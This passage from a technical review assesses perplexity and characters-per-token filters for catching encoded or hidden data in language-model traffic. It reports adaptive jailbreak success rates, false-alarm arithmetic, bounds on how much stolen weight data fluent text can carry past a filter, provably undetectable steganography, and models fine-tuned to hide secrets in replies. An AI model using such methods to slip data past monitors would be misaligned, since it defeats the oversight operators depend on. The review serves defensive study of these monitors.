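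The threshold is 38,276, or about 15 bits per token, which lets through 99.9% of real text. It can't be compared directly with the perplexity of 14 that Llama 3.2 gave the classic books, because the filter uses a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it and so predicts much less well. On ordinary text, the bigram model's perplexity was higher than Llama 2's but rose and fell with it. The 4,096 in the windowing example can't be compared with the threshold either, because it came from an ideal model of random Base64.

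Boreiko and colleagues also tested the filter on prompts, using five known methods for getting a model to answer 300 harmful requests. Two of the methods search for strings of tokens without regard to fluency, and the filter reduced their success rate to practically zero when the attacker ignored it. When the researchers restricted the search to strings that pass the filter, the stronger of the two succeeded in 82% of cases averaged over ten models, compared with 89% without any filter.

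They also compared the bigram lookup table with neural language models, using 50 requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Without a filter, the strongest attack succeeded 90% of the time. An adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time against the bigram filter, and equally often against windowed and whole-prompt filters that used Llama 2's own probabilities. Getting past the windowed Llama 2 filter took about 4.5 times as much computation as getting past the bigram filter.

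We can learn little about leaks from the success rates, since an attack on a prompt has to steer the model, while a leak has to carry data that someone can recover. But unlike a capable language model, a bigram table can't decode a cipher or use the conversation to predict the encoded text, and that would help with outputs in case A.

The filter can miss encodings that use only common token pairs. When the researchers translated their requests into other languages, the filter rejected 68.7% of those in Finnish and 29.0% of those in German, but none in Chinese or Korean, although they had built the table from a nominally English collection. A likely explanation is that the tokenizer cuts Chinese and Korean into small pieces, with so few distinct pieces that most pairs are common. A string of binary digits would probably pass for the same reason.

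### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan's filter, published in October 2025, divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and flags the text if the result is too low, so it doesn't need probabilities. It relies on how tokenizers are usually built. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a training collection, until common words have become single tokens. Strings that are rare in the collection don't get long tokens, so the tokenizer splits encoded text into short ones.

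In the shift-cipher example from the previous section, encoding a 613-character passage of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech lowers the number of characters per token from 4.8 to 2.1. This score takes almost no extra computation, because software already has to split a text into tokens before a model can read it.

To test the filter on prompts, researchers collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: Base64, binary digits, the shift cipher, reversed text, and "leetspeak", which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits. For each of four tokenizers, they then chose the threshold that best separated the roughly 100,000 encoded prompts from the originals.

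| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each of the other four encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The figures in the last column are identical for Base64, binary, leetspeak and a shift cipher. These encodings have little in common, so the filter is unlikely to have missed exactly the same share of each. The original prompts, however, are the same in every comparison, so nearly all the errors must be ordinary prompts that the filter wrongly flagged. Each comparison contains equal numbers of original and encoded prompts, so the false positive rate is about twice the error rate, between 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. The filter caught almost every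 encoded prompt in the collection, even when the text was only about three tokens long.

These are the best results anyone has reported for encoded text in particular, but Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have measured accuracy on the same prompts they used to choose the thresholds, since they mention no others. This probably makes little difference for similar prompts, because they had only a single number to fit and many prompts, but the results don't show how well the thresholds would work on another kind of text. They also encoded every prompt in full. For partly encoded text, they suggest a sliding window of five tokens and show one example, but they don't measure how often it works.

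The filter fails on languages such as Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text has few characters per token, as encoded text does. The proposed fix uses GPT-2's tokenizer as a second tokenizer. It splits a Chinese character into several tokens that are meaningless on their own, but decoding each token separately still gives at least one character. The three characters of 你好吗 ("How are you?") become six tokens, which decode separately to at least six characters, twice the original length. For English, plain or encoded, the total decoded length equals the original length. A ratio of decoded to original length above 1 therefore indicates another script, to which the filter's usual threshold doesn't apply. The fix doesn't help with encoded Chinese or Arabic text, which Zychlinski and Kainan leave aside.

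### Why perplexity did worse in the same test

Zychlinski and Kainan also computed the perplexity of their prompts, using three small models of 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity alone didn't clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals, but the two groups separated when they added characters per token. They show this in a plot of the scores and give no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell how large the gap was. They also treat the five encodings as one group, which makes it unclear whether perplexity failed on all of them or only on some.

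The theory in the previous section predicts that a perplexity filter may have trouble with binary encoding, which turns each letter into eight digits. Each digit is 0 or 1, so it carries at most 1 bit. If every digit is a token, a model that has recognised the pattern can predict the text with a perplexity of 2 or less. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes, the limit is 8. Either way, the encoded prompt can score lower than ordinary English, and a filter that flags only high scores will then miss it. Measuring characters per token avoids this problem because the digits still form short tokens.

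Perplexity and characters per token miss different encodings, which is a reason to use both. A list of words that stand for numbers has as many characters per token as normal prose, so only perplexity would detect it. A shift cipher that a capable reference model can read may have low perplexity but still breaks into short tokens. Both scores could miss long runs of decimal digits. GPT-4o's tokenizer groups digits in threes, which gives 3 characters per token, just above the threshold of 2.92. With a tokenizer that splits digits one by one, perplexity reaches only 10. Detecting these runs would require the simple rule against long digit strings.

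### Tests on model outputs

A limited search found no published test of a perplexity filter on encoded text in model outputs. The closest experiment used outputs manipulated for a different purpose. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied ways to cheat when one language model grades another's answers. They applied a filter with a 10-token window to answers that Command R7B, a small Cohere model, gave to a standard set of questions. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 5% of the untouched answers. They also asked 16 people who knew about the possible manipulations to judge a sample of the answers.

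| Manipulation of the answer | Flagged by the filter | Flagged by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most 5% | 12% |
| Appended phrase found by automated search | 96% | 97% |
| Rewritten answer, with the request to improve it left in | 34% | 95% |
| Invented book reference added | 12% | 96% |
| Hidden instructions to the model before it answers | 10% | 14% |
| Answer made longer | 9% | 49% |
| Claim added that most people rate the answer highly | 7% | 100% |

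The phrase in the second row most resembles encoded data. A search program built it word by word from a vocabulary of 20,000, keeping whatever raised the grade, whether or not it read naturally. The filter caught nearly all the answers containing this phrase, which suggests that a windowed filter can find a short improbable passage inside a normal reply. It was almost useless against fluent additions, even ones that every human judge noticed. It flagged 7% of the answers with the claim about popularity, barely above the rate for untouched answers.

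In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues also compute a score from a model's outputs, based on how uncertain the model was about its tokens. They use it to judge whether the prompt was an attack and don't test whether the output contains hidden data.

Some of the results on prompts should also apply to outputs. A tokenizer splits a Base64 string the same way in both, and a reference model given only the string assigns it the same score. The high detection rates for characters per token should therefore hold for an output that consists entirely of encoded English. They would probably also hold for encrypted data in Base64, which contains even fewer familiar strings.

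The thresholds and false positive rates are much less likely to carry over to chatbot replies. The prompts in Zychlinski and Kainan's collection include questions about ethics, instructions about a video game and captions for science exhibits. Chatbot replies contain far more program code, tables, formulas and links, many of which have short tokens or high perplexity even when they contain no encoded text. An encoded secret in a reply is also likely to be a short string surrounded by normal text, whereas the large tests used fully encoded prompts.

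The experiments also do not show how much the perplexity of an encoded output falls when the reference model can read the conversation, because a prompt filter usually scores text without any earlier context that could explain an encoded string.

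## How often does the filter flag legitimate text?

Published false positive rates for perplexity filters range from 0.04% to 16%, depending largely on where researchers set the threshold and what they counted as ordinary text. Nearly all of them come from tests on prompts. For outputs, a limited search found only a 5% cap on the false positive rate in Alazraki and colleagues' test of manipulated answers. They set that cap in advance, so it doesn't show how low the rate could go.

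### The two founding studies of 2023

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts with machine-made adversarial suffixes and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts included conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension passages and requests about Python code. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. The highest-scoring prompts tended to be single words and short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages.

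Because of these overlaps, Alon and Kamfonas added the prompt's length in tokens as a second feature and trained a small classifier on the two numbers. A suffix makes an attack long, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. They compared the classifier with plain thresholds using the F2 score:

F2 = 5C / (5C + 4M + A)

Here C is the number of attacks caught, M the number missed and A the number of false alarms, so a missed attack counts four times as much as a false alarm. The test set contained 359 machine-made attacks and about 26,000 ordinary prompts. We can use these counts and the published scores to estimate roughly how many false alarms each rule raised.

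| Rule | F2 score on machine-made attacks | Implied false alarms | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 87.0% | about 250 | 1% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 91.6% | 20 to 90 | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 99.1% | about 1 | below 0.01% |

The classifier performed very well against this one kind of attack, but it missed all 23 hand-written attacks in the test, which were fluent. Length would also be a poor guide to leaks in case A. A 256-bit key takes only 43 characters in Base64, so a classifier that had learned to pass short, surprising text would probably pass the key too. It might do better in case B, where an attacker has enough stolen data to fill long replies.

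Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used each of five open chatbots to measure the perplexity of its own prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so the filter flagged none of the unmodified requests. It caught practically every request with an adversarial suffix.

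Jain and colleagues tested the filter on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. On average, it flagged 6.29% of them when it scored the whole prompt and 8.87% when it scored 10-token windows. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% with ChatGLM as the reference model and 16% with Guanaco. The threshold came from AdvBench requests, which are probably more alike than everyday instructions, and that would make it too low for AlpacaEval. Jain and colleagues called it "untenable" to drop one in ten legitimate queries.

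Both studies used reference models from 2019 to 2023. Newer models predict ordinary text better, which should make some false alarms rarer. Both studies also focused on one kind of attack, machine-generated suffixes added to prompts. Their lists of the kinds of text that cause trouble are still more useful than their percentages.

### What later tests found

NVIDIA offers perplexity filters for prompts in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for screening chatbot inputs and outputs. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, one of these filters scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately with a large version of GPT-2. It caught 49 of 50 prompts with adversarial suffixes or prefixes and flagged only 0.04% of harmless ones. The threshold of about 1,846 is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, which guaranteed that detection rate. The false positive rate is more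 informative, though NVIDIA warns of significantly more false alarms on code and on languages other than English.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Jain and colleagues set theirs just above the scores of a set of plain requests, while NVIDIA set its threshold just below the scores of a set of attacks. When attacks score as high as adversarial suffixes do, NVIDIA's method gives a much higher threshold and far fewer false alarms. An operator screening outputs could use that method only if encoded leaks also scored much higher than ordinary replies, but a reference model that can decode the leaks may give them quite low scores.

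A second NVIDIA filter divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. It is meant to catch long, predictable prompts, such as elaborate role-play instructions, so it would not help against gibberish. It flagged 7.44% of harmless prompts and caught only 31.19% of attacks. NVIDIA's staff inspected the false alarms and found that some were attacks mislabelled as harmless. Such mistakes can make measured false positive rates somewhat too high, and when the rate is very low, a few of them can account for much of it.

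Perplexity can separate real user messages from optimised gibberish almost perfectly. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found this when it used a one-billion-parameter Llama model to compare messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with 128 optimised strings that could identify a stolen model.

The filter did much worse when *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested it on documents that an attacker plants in a collection for a model to retrieve. On one set of 495 clean passages, scored with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the mean perplexity was 29.0 and the standard deviation was 101.1. Because perplexity can't fall below 1, a spread that large means at least one clean passage scored nearly 400 or higher. The planted documents were fluent and clustered around 12.2. The filter scored 0.548 on this set and 0.760 on another, where 0.5 means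 guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

A filter can also raise few alarms because it measures the wrong thing. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tried a windowed perplexity filter at five thresholds on 100 fluent attack prompts sent to six models. It raised no alarms in 3,000 records. They didn't test it on harmless prompts, so its false positive rate is unknown.

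### Legitimate text that looks random

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* points out that perplexity is the best possible statistic for distinguishing between text that follows the reference model's predictions and tokens drawn uniformly at random. But a chatbot's traffic also contains legitimate random strings. Raising the filter's threshold cannot separate these from encrypted data in the same alphabet, because the two look statistically identical.

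The table gives the lowest average score such strings can get from an ideal reference model that has recognised the format. The calculation treats all symbols as equally likely, which is right for hashes and only roughly right for the rest. The number of characters per token is an assumption and differs between tokenizers.

| String | Possible symbols | Characters per token | Lowest average perplexity |
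|---|---|---|---|
| Image data in Base64 | 64 | 2 | 4,096 |
| Unrelated numbers in a table | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Protein sequence | 20 | 2 | 400 |
| Hash in hexadecimal | 16 | 2 | 256 |
| DNA sequence | 4 | 3 | 64 |
| Word-search grid | 26 | 1 | 26 |

Real reference models predict text less well than an ideal one, so their scores will usually be higher. A filter with access to the conversation could give low scores to strings the generating model copied from it, but a filter for case A normally lacks that access, as explained earlier.

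Hashes are probably the most common cause of false alarms for coding assistants. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from a file, and it changes completely if the file changes at all. Programmers use hashes to identify versions of their code and to check downloads, and a file listing a project's software packages may contain hundreds of them. Database records and user accounts often have random identifiers too. Some programs that scan source code for leaked passwords measure how random each string is, and they also raise false alarms, because a version identifier can look just like a secret key.

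Web developers sometimes write a small image directly into a page as Base64. A three-kilobyte icon becomes 4,000 characters, and compressed image data is close to random, so the characters' statistics don't distinguish the icon from a stolen file. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found that the prompt-injection scanner in LLM Guard, a package of ready-made security scanners, wrongly flagged harmless documents given to an AI agent that contained embedded images or platform-specific formatting. That scanner is a trained classifier rather than a perplexity filter, so unusual formatting can cause false alarms in other kinds of screen too.

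Minifying code makes it load faster by deleting spaces and shortening variable names to a letter or two. Ordinary code is highly predictable, partly because its names and layout follow conventions, and minifying removes much of that predictability. Whether a table of numbers has high perplexity depends on how the tokenizer groups the digits.

Biologists and chemists work with long strings of letters that aren't words. A protein is a chain of building blocks of 20 kinds, and biologists write each kind as one letter. Chemists write molecules as text; aspirin, for example, is CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O. That string probably appears many times in a reference model's training data, but the string for a compound designed last week can't be there.

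A reply in a language or dialect that was rare in the reference model's training data also has high perplexity, even though the text isn't random. The excess arises because the model predicts that language poorly, so a better model would reduce it. The same is true of deliberate misspellings in a story's dialogue.

Users sometimes ask for text that looks like gibberish, such as a strong password, a cipher for a treasure hunt or a sentence converted to Base64. A 15-by-15 word-search puzzle would contain about 1,060 bits if all its letters were random, more than four 256-bit encryption keys. Only the conversation shows that such a reply is innocent, and in case A the same conversation may contain a hidden instruction.

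Very short replies are a different problem, because an average over a few tokens is unreliable. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 136.60 and "This film is bad" 237.38. With one typing error, "This film is goodd" scores 1,044.97, above Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000.

A perplexity filter can't score a one-token message if the reference model has no preceding text to predict it from. This happened to Alon and Kamfonas with user messages such as "yes", "thanks" and "389". An operator can give the model a standard opening to start from or exempt very short replies, but an exemption lets an attacker send data in small pieces.

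Models also produce gibberish when they malfunction. An operator might want to know about the malfunction, but flagging it is a false alarm in a search for leaks. A limited search found no study that measured how often a perplexity filter flags each of these kinds of output separately.

### The arithmetic of rare leaks

A false positive rate that looks low can still mean that almost every flagged reply is innocent. Security researchers call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a paper on hidden channels in language-model output, cites Stefan Axelsson's article of 2000 on the fallacy in intrusion detection, the search for break-ins on computer networks. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that really carry a leak, is

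precision = D·r / (D·r + F·(1 − r))

where D is the share of leaks the filter catches, r is the base rate and F is the false positive rate.

Suppose a service sends 10 million replies a day, 100 of them carry a leak (a base rate of 0.001%), and the filter catches 90 of those.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
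| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.04% | 4,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, reviewers would read about 1,100 legitimate replies for every real leak. If each took two minutes, a day's false alarms would require more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts, or over 3,300 hours of work. At 0.01%, four or five people could handle them. For at least half of the flagged replies to be real leaks, the filter could raise no more than 90 false alarms a day, or one for every 111,000 replies.

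No published false-positive rate on prompts is nearly that low. NVIDIA's 0.04% is the lowest from a filter that uses perplexity alone, and Alon and Kamfonas's classifier did better only on attacks that were reliably long. The characters-per-token filter from the previous section wrongly flagged 0.4% to 1.2% of ordinary prompts, which would mean 40,000 to 120,000 false alarms a day at this scale.

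The assumption of 100 leaks a day may be far too high. With 10 leaks a day, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.01% has a precision of 0.9% instead of 8%. The table also assumes 90% detection at every false positive rate, but an operator usually lowers that rate by raising the threshold, which lets more leaks through.

The filter can flag legitimate random strings, such as hashes and random identifiers. If one reply in a thousand contains a string that scores as high as a leak would, a service that sends 10 million replies a day will get 10,000 false alarms a day from those replies alone. Any threshold high enough to let them all pass also lets through stolen data in the same format.

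Low rates are also hard to measure. When a filter raises no false alarms on n independent samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An operator would need about 30,000 legitimate replies with no false alarms to be confident of a rate below 0.01%, and 300,000 for 0.001%. Someone would also have to make sure that none of those replies contained a real leak.

How much low precision matters depends on what the operator is protecting. Karvonen argues that many false alarms are tolerable when the filter guards a model's weights. In case A, each false alarm may interrupt a user's work, and a delayed or blocked reply is a problem for the user even if a reviewer clears it later.

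### Making false alarms rarer

Separate thresholds for prose, code, web addresses and each major language would prevent the most predictable false alarms. The threshold for code could be high enough to let minified scripts pass without weakening the check on prose. But each category needs its own sample of legitimate text, and an attacker can disguise data as whichever category has the most lenient threshold. If the filter allows strings that look like 64-character hashes, an attacker can write stolen data in hexadecimal and split it into 64-character strings, each holding 32 bytes. A list of 100 such strings would hold more than three kilobytes, enough for a typical email.

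Giving the reference model more context can also help, as long as an attacker hasn't tampered with that context. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) does this with security logs, which record events such as logins. It trains a language model on normal logs and computes each new entry's perplexity given information from past entries. Log entries are full of file names and identifiers that would look strange in prose, but the model can learn where to expect them. For chatbot output, the operator could train the reference model on a customer's earlier replies or show it a sample of them. That would make unusual formats and vocabulary less surprising, but the characters of a new hash would remain unpredictable because each hexadecimal digit would still carry 4 bits.

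Another approach is to compare how surprising a text is with how surprising it would be expected to be. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) identifies machine-written text by dividing its log-perplexity under one model by a measure of how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. This correction should reduce false alarms on subjects where any writer would be hard to predict. The researchers also scored sequences of random tokens, which still stood out after the correction, averaging about 1.35 compared with about 1 for human writing. However, they drew those tokens from the model's whole vocabulary, while a hash uses only 16 characters. Once a model has recognised a hash, its predictions will be spread across those characters, so the expected surprise will also be high and the ratio could be close to 1. The correction would make encrypted data in hexadecimal harder to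 detect for the same reason.

Scoring longer passages reduces false alarms too, but it makes short leaks harder to detect. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) found this trade-off with LLM Guard's prompt-injection scanner. When the scanner checked prompts sentence by sentence, it caught more attacks than when it checked the full text, but it also flagged more harmless prompts.

### Checking what the filter flags

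No threshold is likely to give acceptable precision by itself, so the operator needs an automated way to screen flagged replies before a human reviews them. A second program could try to decode the string, check whether a hash matches a file in the user's project, or ask a language model whether the user had requested random text. Running these checks on every reply would take a lot of computation, but running them on 1% of replies would be manageable.

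Suppose a second check clears 99% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of the real leaks. With a first-stage false positive rate of 1%, daily false alarms fall from 100,000 to 1,000, and the number of leaks caught falls from 90 to about 85. Precision rises from 0.09% to nearly 8%. This calculation assumes that the second check works equally well on everything the first one flags, but both checks may fail on the hardest cases, such as encrypted data with no key available. If the second check takes the conversation as input, the hidden instruction that caused the leak could also cause the check to miss it.

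Jain and colleagues suggested sending suspicious prompts to another defence instead of discarding them. One option they tested was to have a second model paraphrase the prompt, which disrupts an adversarial suffix. Paraphrasing every prompt lowered the quality of the chatbots' answers by about 10 to 15%, so they recommended it mainly for prompts that a detector had already flagged. Paraphrasing would suit outputs less well, because it might destroy encoded data but would also ruin a legitimate hash or working code.

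They also proposed using perplexity as part of a larger effort to identify malicious users. In theory, pooling alarms by account could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose 500,000 accounts each receive 20 replies a day, and every legitimate reply has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. If the operator investigates only accounts with five or more alarms in a day, it will wrongly investigate fewer than one account a day on average.

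False alarms aren't independent, though, because a programmer who works with hashes may set off the filter all day, while most other users never do. Pooling would pick out the programmer every time. It would also miss a password leaked in a single reply, and a thief in case B could evade detection by spreading his requests over many accounts. In case A, the account belongs to the victim, so an operator who treats repeated alarms as evidence of bad intent would be investigating the wrong person.

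### Blocking, delaying or warning

Alon and Kamfonas note that the right balance depends partly on how much harm is done by failing a legitimate user compared with releasing a harmful response. Instead of blocking a flagged reply, the operator can show the text but prevent images from loading automatically, hold a tool call until the user approves it, or release the reply and log it for later review. Stopping an automatic request inconveniences the user little if the alarm was false, and it closes one of the main routes for leaking data. It does nothing if the attacker is the person reading the reply, as he may be in case B.

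Warnings and approval requests work only while people take them seriously. Alon and Kamfonas refer to research on alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff who hear too many false alarms from monitors stop responding to them. At a precision of 0.09%, a reviewer who cleared every alarm without looking would be right 99.91% of the time. Reviewers also have to read private conversations, so each false alarm slightly reduces some user's privacy.

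The first check delays every reply, whether or not it raises an alarm. In NVIDIA's tests on prompts, its perplexity filters, running on a separate local server, took 115 milliseconds on average with a graphics processor and about two seconds without one. The operator also has to decide whether to let text through or block it when the filter stops working. NVIDIA's software lets every request through and logs the failure without telling the user. Blocking everything instead would cause a false alarm on every legitimate reply.

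### Who bears the errors

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups of users. For example, suppose 2% of replies are in languages that the reference model covers poorly, and the filter flags 30% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is about 1.1%, close to the rates above, but more than half of the false alarms come from that 2% of replies.

Differences of this size do occur. The bigram filter described in the previous section rejected most of the requests in Finnish, and the characters-per-token filter has trouble with Chinese and Arabic. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a detector of machine-written text that is not a perplexity filter. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of human writing in a benchmark, but on control web pages it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual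 ones. They counted every flagged page as an error, which they say overstates the rates, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

In tests on prompts, some false alarms come from users' spelling mistakes. Chatbots rarely misspell words by accident, so people who write with errors should have less trouble with an output filter than with a prompt filter. But an output filter can still flag legitimate replies in a regional dialect or a small language, or replies full of protein sequences for a biologist. If the filter blocks what it flags, the service becomes less reliable for people who need such replies than for everyone else.

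An operator can look for such differences by measuring the false positive rate separately for each language and type of work, and can then adjust the thresholds. The data needed for this is often missing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used a labelled multilingual collection that included Chinese, German, Russian and Italian but not French, Dutch, Japanese or Spanish. It therefore treated all languages other than English as one group when estimating how much machine-written text its detector caught. For smaller languages, an operator may have too few replies to set a reliable threshold, and would have to choose between frequent false alarms and a weaker check.

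## How much hidden data can fluent text carry past the filter?

An attacker who knows that a perplexity filter is running can encode data by choosing among texts that score below its threshold. The amount of data matters most for model weights, which Karvonen wanted to protect when he proposed the filter in July 2024.

### The 2024 proposal

Karvonen's proposal builds on Redwood Research's upload limits and assumes that the data centre has perfect physical security, so that model weights can leave only through its internet connection. Karvonen would treat everything that leaves the inference servers as tokens, score it with a small language model, and block or flag whatever has high perplexity. The small model would cost very little to run compared with the large model being served, and the scoring could run offline, so users wouldn't have to wait for it. Karvonen expected terabytes of weights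 to be extremely hard to disguise as natural language.

The post's arithmetic concerns traffic that the filter doesn't stop. If 1 gigabyte a day leaves unfiltered, a thief needs 2,000 days to move the two terabytes of GPT-4's weights. If the filter reads everything but the operator still releases 100 megabytes of flagged outputs a day, the theft takes 20,000 days, or about 55 years. Compressing the weights first would shorten both times. Tenfold compression, for example, would cut 2,000 days to 200. Brown, Rivera and colleagues examine this risk in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

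Karvonen concludes that the filter could tolerate a very high false positive rate, but this depends on how much traffic there is. A daily leak of 100 megabytes is only 0.01% of the roughly one terabyte of tokens a day mentioned earlier. If the filter flagged 1% of the traffic and the operator released all the flagged text, 10 gigabytes of it would leave every day. A thief who could fill that text with stolen data would need 200 days, compared with 20,000 days at 100 megabytes a day.

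The figures also leave out the stolen data that text can carry past the filter. A short calculation shows how much that could be.

### Counting the texts that pass

A text with a total surprisal of B bits has a probability of 2^−B under the reference model. The probabilities of all texts of a given length add up to 1, so at most 2^B of them can have a probability of 2^−B or more. If the filter allows up to 3 bits, for example, every passing text has a probability of at least 1/8, so at most eight texts of a given length can pass.

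A sender who wants to convey any message of k bits needs 2^k different texts, one for each possible message. If at most 2^B texts can pass, then k can't exceed B. Capping the mean surprisal of an N-token text at b bits, which means capping its perplexity at 2^b, caps its total surprisal at b × N. Therefore

hidden bits ≤ b × N

or at most b hidden bits per token. The sender can also vary the length of the reply, but if replies have at most 1,024 tokens, this adds no more than 10 bits to each.

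The bound holds for any encoding and any reference model. Rinberg and colleagues use the same counting argument to bound how much data can get past their own check, which re-runs the generating model. A filter that scores windows of text also has a bound, but the filter's threshold is usually higher because ordinary replies contain short surprising passages.

Suppose the threshold is a perplexity of 32, so b is 5 bits. Without the filter, a thief who could choose freely from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) tokens would send 17 bits per token. The filter therefore guarantees a slowdown of only 17/5, or 3.4 times. The table repeats this calculation for other thresholds, assuming that the thief controls one terabyte of tokens a day, stored at 17 bits each, and wants two terabytes of weights.

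| Threshold (perplexity) | Most hidden bits per token | Guaranteed slowdown | Shortest time to move the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 17 | – | 2 days |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1.7 times | 3.4 days |
| 32 | 5 | 3.4 times | 6.8 days |
| 16 | 4 | 4.3 times | 8.5 days |
| 8 | 3 | 5.7 times | 11.3 days |
| 2 | 1 | 17 times | 34 days |

A real thief would probably leak data more slowly than the bound allows. But the filter can't guarantee anything close to 2,000 days at this volume of traffic, because that would require a perplexity threshold of about 1.01. The first threshold in the table, which is close to the 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas tried on prompts, would less than double the thief's minimum time.

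### Why the threshold can't go much lower

If the threshold is too low, the filter will flag ordinary text. Under Llama 3.2, *Frankenstein* has a perplexity of about 11 and Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* about 24, so a threshold of 8 would flag both books and a threshold of 16 would flag *Leaves of Grass*. Perplexity varies more among single chatbot replies than among such long samples, so the threshold has to be high enough to pass the more surprising replies.

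Tuning the reference model to the operator's traffic makes a stricter threshold possible. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, such tuning reduced the compressed size of chat text from 18% of the original to 9%, or from about 5.8 bits per token to 2.9 at four bytes per token. With the general model, a perplexity threshold of 32 (5 bits per token) would have flagged the average reply.

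No reference model can remove the entropy from the generating model's own random choices. This entropy may be quite low. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) notes that language models often put most of the probability on a few candidates, so many tokens carry little entropy. If the entropy were half a bit per token, and the operator could somehow set the threshold at exactly that level, a thief using all the traffic in the table would need at least 68 days to extract the data.

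Replay verification gets below this floor by re-running the generating model with the same random numbers, which leaves far fewer tokens acceptable at each position. A perplexity filter runs without the random numbers the server should have used, so it has to accept any reply the model might plausibly have written.

### Hidden data that scores like ordinary text

The counting bound limits an attacker who only wants to stay below the threshold. A more careful attacker can produce replies whose perplexity scores have the same distribution as those of ordinary replies. The generating model picks words partly at random, and encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key, so in principle the data can replace the random choices without changing how often any particular reply occurs.

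Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved a result in 2002 that covers any test a computer can run efficiently, including perplexity filters with any reference model and threshold, and other fluency scores. Rinberg and colleagues restate it for language models. If standard cryptography is secure and the test flags a share α of ordinary texts, messages can be hidden so that it flags at most α + δ of the texts carrying them. Here δ measures how far the encryption falls short of perfect randomness, and it is normally tiny.

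When the filter catches leaks at the same rate as it flags legitimate replies (D = F), precision equals the base rate, so a flagged reply is no more likely to carry a leak than one picked at random. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because it raises both rates equally.

In the theorem, the hidden message can't be much longer than the min-entropy of ordinary text, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the most likely text. A question with one nearly certain answer therefore leaves almost no room for a message. The method in the proof is also inefficient, so the theorem shows that such a scheme exists but doesn't show that a thief could run it on a busy server.

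Later research has made the idea more practical. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes a 2023 method by de Witt and colleagues that preserves the model's probabilities exactly, but makes some errors in the hidden message and needs too much computation to suit a full vocabulary. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* presents a method whose capacity can approach the entropy of the model's text, which is the maximum for any undetectable scheme.

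In case B, the attacker can use such methods because he controls the server and sees the generating model's probabilities. He doesn't need to know the filter's reference model, since his replies have the same distribution as ordinary ones and so score the same under every model. Keeping the reference model secret would mainly hinder an attacker who tried to exceed the ordinary rate by keeping his replies' perplexity just below the threshold.

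Replies that carry hidden data can also still answer users' questions. In a comment on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a reader suggests that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Replacing the replies with raw data would cause such failures, so a thief could use far more of the traffic by hiding the data in genuine answers.

### Models trained to leak

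An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone deploys it. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) fine-tuned three open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to take a secret from the prompt and hide it in a fluent reply. If an organisation used such a model for public communications, an outsider with the right key could read the organisation's secrets from the published text.

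The secrets were four letters long, and the models had to encode them as 32 bits in 32 tokens. Four random letters hold only about 19 bits, so the replies carried roughly 0.6 bits of secret information per token. On new secrets in familiar kinds of prompt, the share of replies that encoded all 32 bits correctly ranged from 9% to 78%, depending on the model, the training and the encoding. Some models did much worse on unfamiliar prompts, including one that fell from 75% to 2%.

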